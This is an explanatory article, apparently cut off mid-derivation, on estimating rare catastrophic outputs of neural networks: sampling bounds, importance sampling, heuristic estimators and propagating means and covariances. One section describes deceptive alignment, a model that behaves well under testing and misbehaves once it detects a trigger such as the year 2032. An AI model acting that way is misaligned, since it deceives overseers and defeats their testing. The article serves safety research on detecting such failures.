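# Estimating Rare Catastrophic Failures in Neural Networks Without Sampling, and How Independence Assumptions Fail

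## Rare catastrophic outputs and why random testing misses them

Low probability estimation is the problem of working out how often a machine-learning model produces a particular output when that output is too rare to turn up in testing. Most of the interest in it comes from AI safety, where a developer may need to know whether a system that has behaved well on every tested input would do something disastrous once in a billion uses.

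The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has produced much of the theory on this subject. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI engineering assistant that takes a user's project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. The assistant's designers can tolerate an occasional poor suggestion, but not an action that causes large-scale harm, such as creating a doomsday device. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but doesn't meet this definition.

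Turning the worry into mathematics takes two more ingredients. One is a catastrophe detector $C$, a program that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The other is an input distribution $D$, an exact rule for generating inputs at random. The quantity of interest is then

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1],$$

the probability that the assistant does something catastrophic on an input from $D$. This is the tail probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem in the same way for any model and any formal yes-or-no property of its output. The property need not be simple. "$M$ writes buggy code", they suggest, could mean that GPT-4 looks at the code, considers a fixed question about bugs, and ends its answer with yes. Nor does it matter much that chatbots choose their words partly at random, since, as Hilton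 (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, points out, one can count the random bits as part of the input.

Recognising a real catastrophe is harder than recognising a bug. ARC assumes that a workable detector exists but is too expensive to run on every output after release. If developers could run it on every output, they could filter out the catastrophic ones and would not need to estimate $p$.

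### Networks and random variables

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its list by a table of constants, the weights, and then passes every entry of the result through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The numbers that a layer computes on a given input are its activations, one for each unit, and the number of units is the layer's width. The plainest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), is nothing more than this repeated:

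$$M(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big).$$

Here the $W$s are the tables of weights, $\phi$ is the fixed function and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. Language models use a more complex design, the transformer, which usually has MLPs inside it. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

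Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs on example data are good. After that the weights stay fixed, and $p$ is a definite number that depends only on the weights, $D$ and $C$. If $C$ is also a network, then $C(M(x))$ is a bigger network whose output is 0 or 1. No information is missing, so the only difficulty is computing $p$.

When the input is random, every activation is a random variable, meaning a quantity whose value depends on chance. The mean $E[X]$ of a random variable $X$ is its long-run average, its variance $E[(X - E[X])^2]$ measures how widely it spreads around the mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of two random variables, $E[XY] - E[X]E[Y]$, is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Two variables are independent if learning one gives no information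 about the other. Independent variables have zero covariance, but dependent variables can have zero covariance too. For example, if $X$ is $-1$, $0$ or $1$ with equal chance and $Y = X^2$, their covariance is zero even though $X$ determines $Y$.

The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the bell curve. Its mean and variance determine it completely, and means and covariances determine a joint Gaussian distribution over several variables. A Gaussian's tails shrink quickly. A Gaussian variable is more than three standard deviations above its mean about once in 740 draws, and more than six above it about once in a billion.

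### What random testing can establish

The mean of a variable that is only ever 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. So $p$ is the mean of $C(M(x))$, and the obvious way to estimate it is Monte Carlo sampling: run the model on $N$ random inputs and take the fraction that fail. The answer is right on average, with variance $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error,

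$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give this formula for engineers who want to know how often a structure such as a bridge will fail in earthquakes. The product $pN$ is the expected number of failures in $N$ runs, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, whatever the value of $p$. For $p = 10^{-9}$, that means $10^{11}$ runs. Beck and Zuev also point out that the formula doesn't depend on how many dimensions the input has or how oddly shaped the set of failures is, which makes Monte Carlo sampling hard to beat when failures are common.

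With any practical $N$, though, a rare failure usually does not appear at all. A test with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure probability $p$. The chance of $N$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/N$, and any larger $p$ would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. None of the published series included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate still ranged from 4 in 1,000 for the largest series to 12 in 100 for the smallest.

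The same problem arises in testing language models, but with larger numbers. After a million runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, and lowering that bound to $10^{-9}$ takes three billion runs without a failure. The bound is not an estimate of the rate itself because, as Wu and Hilton observe, a sample mean of zero doesn't distinguish a true rate of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

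Small tests can miss harmful behavior in practice. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely token at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the rates were 0.3% and 17.9%. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare errors could produce false positives across 10,000 answers, so the larger figures may be somewhat too high.

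### Looking for the failure on purpose

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $Q$, on which the failure is commoner, and then corrects for having done so. Each failing input counts for the ratio of its probability under $D$ to its probability under $Q$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1] = E_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,C(M(x))\right].$$

The equation is exact as long as $Q$ can produce every failing input that $D$ can. The ideal $Q$ is $D$ restricted to the failing inputs, and Beck and Zuev show that a single sample from it would give $p$ exactly. But writing down that distribution requires already knowing $p$, so in practice someone has to search for a $Q$ that approximates it, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on that search. Suppose a model can fail in two ways, with probabilities $10^{-9}$ and $9 \times 10^{-9}$, and $Q$ hardly ever reaches the more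 common one. Repeated runs will then give roughly $10^{-9}$, ten times too low, with no sign in the data that anything is missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this under-coverage. It also reports average efficiency gains of more than 800-fold over Monte Carlo sampling on one family of events rarer than $10^{-7}$, so the method can work very well when the search succeeds.

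Adversarial training also starts with a search. A red team, meaning people or programs that try to make the model misbehave, looks for inputs that trigger the failure. The developers train the model on those inputs until it handles them properly, then the red team searches again. Wu and Hilton note that almost any red-teaming method yields an importance-sampling estimator, provided one can compute the ratios, and that training a model to lower such an estimate is essentially adversarial training. Neither method works if nobody can find, or get close to, a failing input. The red team's failure to find one is also poor evidence that users won't, because users try things the red team never thought of, and some will attack the system with more resources than the red team had.

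Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, and one particular output string counts as the "catastrophe". There is no feasible way to find an input that gives a chosen output, so neither red teaming nor importance sampling will find one that causes the catastrophe. But the outputs look random, so each should have a probability of about $2^{-256}$. Wu and Hilton use this example to show that estimating a probability can be easy even when finding an instance is infeasible.

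### Why one in a billion matters

A failure that never appears in testing can still matter, partly because deployed models handle so many queries. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, at which a behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$ would occur 2,500 times daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a test of a thousand queries can miss behaviours that appear among billions, even if test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

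Inputs change after release, and Hilton gives this as the main reason to study tiny probabilities. A kind of input that makes up a billionth of $D$ may be common next year, or an attacker may send nothing else. Even innocent changes can have large effects. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without any attempt at trickery. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, their estimate of the chance that Qwen2.5-7B would answer harmfully rose from 0.02% to 45% under the worst rewording. In another case, with a different model, the estimate rose from $5 \times 10^{-12}$ to about $10^{-3}$, although the first figure is too small to check by brute force.

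The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a model with harmful aims behaves well as long as it believes it is being trained or tested. In Hilton's example, a model works out on every input whether it is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly until the answer is yes. A red team could forge newspapers from 2032, but a capable model would probably spot the inconsistencies. Estimating the tail probability requires less of testers, because they don't have to identify a specific input that would convince the model. They can randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that the resulting distribution includes a convincing input, however improbable. Then they estimate the probability of catastrophe over the whole distribution.

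The estimated probability of catastrophe is meant to warn that a model may be dangerous, not to forecast how often it will misbehave. The Alignment Research Center argues that the estimate can serve this purpose even if it is inaccurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model would almost never take one by accident, whereas a deceptive model takes them deliberately whenever it misjudges its situation. Even a crude estimate might therefore distinguish the two.

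This argument depends heavily on the choice of $D$. When someone at Hilton's talk asked why a probability on an ordinary distribution should represent an adversarial one, Hilton replied that adversarial training has the same problem, because it also requires someone to think up plausible situations. That is true, but it doesn't reduce the problem. ARC concedes that a deceptive model might wait for an input that the testers don't know about and can't generate, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. An estimate over the testers' distribution would then miss the danger.

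### Working from the weights

Monte Carlo sampling, importance sampling and red-teaming all depend on running the model and observing its outputs. The alternative is to compute the probability of a catastrophic output from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) compares this with integration. One can estimate an integral by averaging the function's values at random points, but evaluating a formula for the integral is far quicker if one exists. Neural networks generally have no usable exact formula, so the hope is to find a good approximation.

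Hilton sketches how this might work for the model that waits for 2032. Suppose an analysis of the weights turns up three neurons, one that responds to the president's name and two that respond to other details, and the model misbehaves when all three fire at once. If each fires on one input in a thousand, and they fire independently, the probability of misbehavior is $10^{-9}$. A hundred thousand runs are enough to measure each neuron's rate to within about 10%, whereas Monte Carlo sampling would need $10^{11}$ runs to measure the probability of misbehavior with the same precision. The estimate also doesn't require finding an input that makes all three neurons fire.

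That calculation assumes the three neurons activate independently. If the same inputs activate all three, the true probability is one in a thousand, a million times the estimate. The estimate is therefore a best guess based on what the analyst has noticed about the network, not a guarantee, and a new observation can overturn it. The $3/N$ limit, though weak, has a known chance of error whatever happens inside the model, and a formal proof that $p$ is below $10^{-9}$ would have no chance of error. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) knowingly gives up that kind of assurance. Accurate estimates of this sort for arbitrary programs are at least NP-hard to compute, so almost certainly no efficient method gets them right in every case. ARC instead treats quantities inside the network as unrelated until someone finds a reason to link them.

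## Estimating a probability by presuming independence

Mathematicians treated quantities as unrelated by default long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, gave the practice a name and asked whether an algorithm could carry it out. Suppose someone knows the averages $E[X]$ and $E[Y]$ and wants $E[XY]$, but knows nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ relate. The presumption of independence is the default guess

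$$E[XY] \approx E[X]\,E[Y].$$

If we presume that two events $A$ and $B$ are independent, we estimate $\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \approx \Pr(A)\Pr(B)$. This amounts to guessing that their covariance is zero. Without information about how the events are related, we have little choice, because we have no more reason to guess a positive covariance than a negative one. We revise the estimate if we find a link between them.

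Christiano and colleagues take the rule from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao, who stated it in two forms. Tao's "basic heuristic" is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. His "advanced heuristic", for events with a known link, is to account for whatever causes the link first, and then treat what is left as independent.

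### Twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. By the prime number theorem, the chance that a random number $x$ up to some large $N$ is prime is roughly $1/\ln N$, and the chance for $x+2$ is practically the same. Calculating the chance that both are prime is very hard, but if we presume independence, we can multiply the two chances to get $1/\ln^2 N$, or about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs below $N$. This estimate grows without limit as $N$ grows. If we also presume independence between different values of $x$, we get probability 1 for the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many such pairs.

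The two events do have known links, though. Every prime above 2 is odd, and if $x$ is odd then so is $x+2$, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number picked blindly. That doubles the estimate. Division by 3 pulls the other way. Under independence, the chance that 3 divides neither number would be $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. But 3 can never divide both $x$ and $x+2$, so the true chance is only $1/3$, and the estimate shrinks by a factor of $3/4$. Division by 5 contributes a factor of $15/16$, division by 7 a factor of $35/36$, and so on. The factors for all the odd primes multiply to 0.660, so the corrected estimate is

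$$2 \times 0.660 \times \frac{N}{\ln^2 N} \approx 1.32\,\frac{N}{\ln^2 N},$$

about 30% above the first guess. For $N = 10^{18}$ the first guess is $5.8 \times 10^{14}$ pairs and the corrected one $7.7 \times 10^{14}$. The actual count is $8.1 \times 10^{14}$. Most of the remaining gap comes from using the density of primes near $N$ for smaller numbers too, where primes are commoner.

A proof would have to rule out every other link between the two events, which is much harder than estimating. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in September when prompted by Romyar Sharifi, lowers the proven bound on infinitely recurring prime gaps to 182, while the twin prime conjecture requires a gap of 2. Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman proved a version of the conjecture for finite number systems, as Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number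 Systems* (2019) reports. They also proved how often the pairs occur in those systems, and the frequency matches the corrected heuristic's prediction.

### Confident and wrong

The same argument gives a wrong answer for $x$ and $x+1$, with no sign of the error in the arithmetic. Each is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs of consecutive primes, and infinitely many in total, again with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

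Christiano and colleagues separate two reasons why such an estimate can miss. The first is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100 the rule predicts about one pair of twin primes, and there are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. That is high, but not high enough to conclude that the reasoning is wrong. They call the second defeasibility, meaning that someone may later notice a link that changes the estimate completely. The "probability 1" for consecutive primes accounted for chance but not for an overlooked link. The same is true of any tail probability that the method produces, so an estimate of $10^{-9}$ for a network does not mean that there is only a one-in-a-billion chance of the network being dangerous.

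Parity is easy to spot. Fermat's last theorem gives a less obvious case. The theorem states that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. If "this number is a sum of two $n$th powers" and "this number is an $n$th power" are independent events, the expected number of solutions is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_a \frac{1}{a^{n-2}}.$$

For $n = 4$ the sum is finite, and the estimated chance that any solution exists is 2.8%. Successive corrections change it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%, and checking more small cases soon brings it close to zero. For $n = 3$ the sum grows without bound, though very slowly. The heuristic predicts about three solutions with $a$ and $b$ below a million, and infinitely many overall.

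There are no solutions for cubes. Finding none below a million is only mildly surprising, since the heuristic gives that about a 5% chance. But the heuristic ignores an algebraic identity that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if no small solutions exist, there are none at all. Taking this into account lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

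Christiano and colleagues regard a reversal like this as unusual. Euler conjectured in 1769 that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ had no solutions, but the same reasoning predicts rare ones, and Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The researchers also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn readers not to rely on that figure because, without a formal standard for a good argument, they couldn't check how easily someone might construct an equally convincing argument for a false claim.

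Accounting for one link may also leave most of the error in place. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, estimates the number of valid Sudoku grids. A grid has 81 cells and 27 constraints, because each row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain the digits 1 to 9 once each. A random filling meets any given constraint about once in 1,070 tries. If all 27 were independent, the expected number of valid grids would be

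$$9^{81} \times \left(\frac{9!}{9^9}\right)^{27} \approx 3 \times 10^{-5},$$

in other words none. Wu then starts from fillings in which every box is already correct and treats the 18 rows and columns as independent given that. This is Tao's advanced heuristic, and it raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$.

Most of the missing factor comes from a dependence between rows. Three correct boxes side by side contain every digit exactly three times, so if two of the rows running through them are correct, the third must be correct too. If we count the valid arrangements of three such boxes exactly, and presume only that the rows as a group are independent of the columns as a group, the estimate becomes $6.66 \times 10^{21}$, within 0.3% of the truth. So presuming independence can be extremely accurate on this problem, or wrong by more than 20 orders of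 magnitude, depending on which quantities we presume are independent.

### Heuristic estimators

To turn this into an algorithm, Christiano and colleagues start from the proof checker, which takes a statement and a purported proof and outputs "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator takes the formal definition of a number $X$ and any set of arguments $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$, and always outputs a best guess, written $\tilde{E}(X, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n)$. It does not find the arguments itself. For twin primes, one argument might be the prime number theorem, another the point about odd numbers, and another the point about division by 3, with the estimate changing as each is added. The estimator has to accept a whole set because a later argument can undercut an earlier one, whereas a single proof settles a question permanently.

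Some procedures of this shape are not sensible, such as one that returns the midpoint of the best proved lower and upper bounds on $X$. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. A reasonable guess for $AB$ is $1/4$, but the only provable bounds are 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule returns $1/2$. It also returns $1/2$ for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so the estimates should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.

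Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate of $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate of $Y$.
- The estimator respects proofs. For any proof that $X \geq 0$ there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
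- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of their separate estimates.

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think" precisely enough for a computer. The three researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they didn't claim that having all six would make an estimator reasonable. Their best candidate can estimate a probability as below 0 or above 1. Three years later Wu still had no satisfactory list of requirements or an algorithm, and treated the universal estimator as an aspiration, but useful estimators for particular kinds of network don't require one.

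The list deliberately omits the property that every valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, because even an ideal reasoner can't satisfy it. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with no reason to favour either, so that the estimate of $A + B + C$ is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ moves the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ are both $-1$, the true sum is $-1$, so the error grows from 1 to 2. That happens a quarter of the time; in the other cases the proof helps. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can cause much larger errors. Given a sum of a thousand such terms, a dishonest adviser could give valid proofs of only the positive terms' values, pushing the estimate to around 500 when the true sum is close to zero.

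### Errors that an estimator should not foresee

A forecaster who already knows that tomorrow's estimate will be higher should raise today's. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose that heuristic estimators should likewise be unable to predict their own errors. Their example is the sum $Y$ of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before it is given any arguments about the digits, the estimator treats each one as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so its estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and one showing that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. The estimator cannot predict the direction of each revision beforehand, and after all twenty calculations it reaches the exact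 answer, 78.

The simplest formal version is called iterated estimation. Writing $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ for the estimate of $Y$ given a set of arguments $\Pi$, it requires that

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \,\big|\, \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

whenever $\Pi'$ is part of $\Pi$. In words, the best guess at a better-informed estimate is the present estimate. A companion property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to see no correlation between its error on one quantity and its estimate of another. If there were one, adding a multiple of the second estimate to the first would improve it.

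Both conditions concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, so a programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for inputs of the form $G(Y \mid \Pi)$, without improving any ordinary estimate. The paper therefore tries an objective condition, called accuracy, which requires the errors to average to zero over an actual distribution of problems, including when weighted by some chosen predictor. Such a rule wouldn't be enough to satisfy accuracy, but accuracy is hard to achieve. For the expected product of several jointly Gaussian variables, computing even a linear estimator that meets the condition is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* on the work rejects accuracy as the right formalisation and leaves open what should replace it.

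### Gate by gate through a circuit

Christiano, Neyman and Xu use Boolean circuits as a setting where an algorithm can actually run. A Boolean circuit takes bits (0s and 1s) as input and passes them through gates such as AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1. The algorithm must estimate the probability that the final gate outputs 1 when every input bit is a fair coin flip. This becomes the problem of estimating a tail probability if a neural network and its catastrophe detector replace the circuit.

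The simplest algorithm goes through the circuit once, in order, and stores a single number for each gate, the estimated probability that it outputs 1. Every input bit gets $1/2$. If a gate's two inputs have stored probabilities $p$ and $q$, the gate gets

$$\text{AND: } pq, \qquad \text{OR: } 1-(1-p)(1-q), \qquad \text{XOR: } p(1-q) + q(1-p),$$

where OR outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR if exactly one is. These formulas are exact when the two inputs to the gate are independent. The algorithm uses them whether or not that is so.

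Take the circuit

$$(x_1 \text{ AND } x_2) \text{ AND } (x_2 \text{ AND } x_3).$$

Each inner gate gets $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, so the output gets $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$. But the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which happens with probability $1/8$. The estimate is too low because the algorithm counts the condition $x_2 = 1$ twice. To correct it, the algorithm only needs to take into account that both inner gates read $x_2$. Given $x_2 = 1$, the two gates are independent and each outputs 1 with probability $1/2$, so the estimate becomes $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$.

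An error of a factor of two is harmless, but such errors compound. If ten AND gates each combine a fresh bit with the same shared bit, and the circuit requires all ten to output 1, the algorithm estimates a probability of $2^{-20}$, while the true probability is $2^{-11}$, 512 times larger. Reused bits can also make an estimate too high. In the paper's worked example, the algorithm returns $30/64$ for a circuit whose true probability is $2/8$, again because two gates share an input. The obvious remedy is to store more than one number per gate, such as the joint probabilities of pairs of gates. Extending this remedy from bits to real-valued activations leads to the methods for propagating means and covariances through neural networks.

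### What a sound presumption buys

When the independence assumption holds, multiplying probabilities takes far fewer samples than direct sampling. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an analyst finds that a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three conditions are all true of the model's output. Suppose the structure of the model and input distribution also shows that the conditions are independent, and that each holds on one input in a million. Then the tail probability is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Seeing each condition happen takes roughly a million samples per condition, or 3 million in total, while seeing one catastrophe by direct sampling would take about $10^{18}$. More precise estimates would take a hundred or more times as many samples with either method, so the ratio would stay about the same.

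However, those samples provide very little evidence that the three conditions are independent. If the true probability were $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate, 3 million runs would still almost certainly include no input that met all three conditions, so confidence in $10^{-18}$ has to come from understanding the model.

SHA-256, the scrambling function from the earlier example, shows how strong the grounds for treating quantities as independent can be. If each operation's inputs are independent, essentially every intermediate bit in the calculation is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Presuming that the 256 output bits are independent too yields the $2^{-256}$ of that example. One more application, across all $2^{256}$ possible 256-bit inputs, answers a question that brute force never could, namely whether any of them produces all zeros:

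$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%.$$

The designers of SHA-256 tried to leave no usable regularity in it, and cryptographers have a strong incentive to find any that remains. Christiano, Neyman and Xu note that it is easy to find arguments that shift this estimate by about $2^{-256}$, but that an argument shifting it by as much as $2^{-128}$, which is still a tiny change, would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

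Expert scrutiny doesn't always catch such a regularity, so the case for presuming independence depends on how thoroughly people have searched for links. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* describes a weakness found in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a structural weakness in the scheme. The discovery cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and the developers withdrew HAWK from the US standards competition the next day.

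### Deduction and induction

Sampling and heuristic estimation also differ in what they count as a reason to change an answer. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a network that takes $n$ bits as input. A simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0, and nothing else about its structure is known. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. A sampling algorithm concludes that the average is 1. A deductive estimator, meaning one that works forward from the definition of the network, concludes that it is

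$$\frac{100}{2^n}.$$

The estimator has been given the outputs on 100 of the $2^n$ inputs. No argument has connected those inputs to the others, so it still assigns the others an expected output of 0. With $n = 100$, its estimate is about $8 \times 10^{-29}$.

This estimate would be a terrible bet. If the 100 inputs were random, the average is almost certainly close to 1, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that a long run of identical samples is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because samples can't overlook a key consideration. But the samples show only that the network returns 1 for some reason, not what that reason is. A deductive estimator can reach 1 only if it receives an argument that explains the behaviour, and the Alignment Research Center believes that a short one exists whenever a network always returns 1. Until the estimator receives such an argument, the gap between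 the two answers shows how much of the network's behaviour is unexplained. Sampling has the opposite weakness for rare failures, because its estimate stays at zero until a failure is sampled, even if the weights contain a clear reason to expect one.

An estimate can avoid randomness without being deductive. A program could choose its 100 inputs with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed formula whose output looks random. It would then give the same answer every time, but as Wu points out, its estimate would still depend on the assumption that unseen inputs behave like the ones it had tried. Nobody has formally defined what makes an estimate deductive, and practical estimates often combine deduction with sampling. In the three-condition example, sampling supplies the rate of each condition, while the step from three rates of $10^{-6}$ to a probability of $10^{-18}$ is deductive.

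## Carrying means, covariances and higher cumulants through a network

The gate-by-gate algorithm for Boolean circuits stores one probability per gate. The activations of a neural network are real numbers, so a single probability can't describe each one, but their means, variances and covariances can describe them approximately. Wu and colleagues calculate these statistics for the first layer from those of the input, then for the second layer from those of the first, and so on to the output, without running the network on any input.

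The network is an MLP with $n$ units in every layer, and its input is $n$ independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are fixed and the algorithm can read them, so all the randomness comes from the input. Much of the theory of wide networks instead fixes an input and averages over random weights, which describes a typical network rather than a particular one.

### Two steps per layer

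Each layer first multiplies the incoming activations $X$ by a weight matrix $W$. The results, $Z = WX$, are the layer's pre-activations. Let $\mu$ be the list of means of $X$, and let $\Sigma$ be its covariance matrix, a table with the variance of each activation on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair everywhere else. Then $Z$ has

$$\text{mean } W\mu \quad\text{and covariance matrix}\quad W\Sigma W^{\top},$$

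where $W^{\top}$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped. Both formulas are exact, whatever the distribution of $X$. In the simplest case, $Z = X_1 + X_2$, they give the familiar rule that the variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance.

The layer then applies its activation function $\phi$ to each pre-activation. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)$ depends on the whole distribution of $Z$, which the mean and variance don't determine, so the algorithm assumes the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, with the means and covariances it has just calculated. The main justification is the central limit theorem. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of many activations, and a sum of many weakly related terms is close to Gaussian even when the terms are not. Christiano and colleagues give another reason, which applies even to short sums. Using a Gaussian assumes the least beyond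 the given means and covariances, and if the true distribution differs, there is no obvious reason to expect it to differ in one direction rather than another.

With a Gaussian pre-activation, the new mean and variance come from one-dimensional integrals. For ReLU these have closed forms, which Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published in 1999. If $Z$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

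$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\, g\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $g$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. A similar formula gives $E[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)^2]$, and subtracting the squared mean leaves the variance. For $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ the mean is 0.399 and the variance is 0.341. For $\mu = -2$ and $\sigma = 1$ the mean is 0.0085. That unit is usually off, and an algorithm that kept only means would put $-2$ into the ReLU and conclude that it is always off.

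For functions without such formulas, the integrals still involve only one variable, so evaluating them numerically takes little compute. For tanh, an S-shaped activation function, Wu and colleagues evaluate the integrand at 100 fixed points, and they concede that this small step arguably counts as sampling.

### Mean propagation and covariance propagation

Mean propagation is the version of the algorithm that uses the least compute. It keeps the mean of every activation but only the average variance $v$ for each layer, and it treats different activations as uncorrelated.

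```
mean = n zeros;  v = 1
for each weight matrix W, in order:
    mean = W × mean
    var[i] = v × (sum of the squared weights in row i of W)
    if an activation function φ follows:
        for each unit i, let Y be Gaussian with mean[i] and var[i]:
            a[i] = average of φ(Y)
            b[i] = average of φ(Y)²
        mean = a
        v = average over all units of (b[i] − a[i]²)
return mean
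```

This takes about $4n^2$ arithmetic operations per hidden layer, roughly the cost of running the network on two inputs. Covariance propagation keeps the whole covariance matrix:

```
mean = n zeros;  Cov = identity matrix
for each weight matrix W, in order:
    mean = W × mean
    Cov  = W × Cov × Wᵀ
    if an activation function φ follows:
        for each unit i, let Y be Gaussian with mean[i] and Cov[i,i]:
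            a[i] = average of φ(Y)
            b[i] = average of φ(Y)²
            c[i] = average slope of φ at Y
        mean = a
        Cov[i,i] = b[i] − a[i]²
        Cov[i,j] = c[i] × c[j] × Cov[i,j]    for i ≠ j
return mean
```

The matrix products now take about $7n^3$ operations per hidden layer. At width 256 that is as much computation as roughly 900 runs of the network, so covariance propagation has to be much more accurate than mean propagation to be worthwhile.

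The new variances in this procedure are exact for Gaussian pre-activations, but the new covariances are approximate. The last line of the loop multiplies each covariance by the average slopes of the two units' activation functions. The slope of ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope is the fraction of inputs on which the unit is on. If two units are each on for half of the inputs, their new covariance is a quarter of the old one.

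### The covariance series

The line comes from the first term of an infinite series. To derive the series, one writes the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family that begins

$$1, \quad z, \quad z^2 - 1, \quad z^3 - 3z, \ \ldots$$

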